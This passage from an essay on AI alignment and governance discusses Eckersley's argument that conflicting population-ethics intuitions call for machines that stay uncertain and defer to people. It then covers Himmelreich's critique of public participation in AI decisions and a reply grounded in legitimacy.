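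Asking the public doesn't solve this. If people share all four intuitions, their answers will contain the cycle, and a model trained on those answers will have to break it at a point nobody chose.

Eckersley would rather keep the machine uncertain. It could leave some pairs of populations unranked, but at least two of the four comparisons would have to stay open, because any three determine the fourth. Or it could give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their chances of being violated must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those chances must be 25% or higher. With n judgements in the cycle, that minimum is 1/n. The machine could then act only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

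This fails if the machine weights several utility functions by their probabilities and maximises the result, because that weighted average is itself an exact utility function, and any exact utility function breaks one of the four judgements. Asking a person also has limits, because the person has the same conflicting intuitions and may have less time. Eckersley accepts that none of the ways to act under this uncertainty is ideal. He also conjectures, without proof, that machines unsure of their goals would be less inclined to take power away from others.

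This matters for the proposal to build a machine that optimises the world for humanity's combined preferences, because the machine's objective would have to include a position on population ethics from the start. It matters little for a chatbot's manners or a delivery route, where a single score can do little harm.

### Himmelreich against "democratising" AI

Someone can believe that the public's views matter and still think we should consult the public less. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes time and money, so it can favour people who have both to spare. It overlaps with the work of legislatures, regulators and courts. Participants can overlook moral problems that they cause, and consultation doesn't repair the injustices that usually prompt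 calls for it. Himmelreich also doubts that most decisions about AI need the public's permission. He would rather make the officials and agencies that already govern technology more democratic.

Much of this is persuasive. An hour in the evening matters to a single parent, and a consultation that a company can ignore may be a poor use of it.

The main reply is that a good decision can still be illegitimate, meaning that whoever made it had no right to. For example, working out the ideal tax rate doesn't give an economist the right to tax people, whereas a parliament has that right even if it picks a worse rate. So even if experts would write a better rulebook than the public, they aren't necessarily entitled to impose it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that when people use AI systems to exercise power over others, the standards for those systems have to be legitimate as well as fair.

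Himmelreich can agree, since he argues that elected governments already have legitimacy and focus groups don't. His argument applies well to an algorithm that advises on parole, because courts can hear complaints about it and legislators can ban it. The argument is weaker for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. No elected body decides how the chatbot should answer a teenager's question about abortion, so public participation wouldn't duplicate an existing institution.
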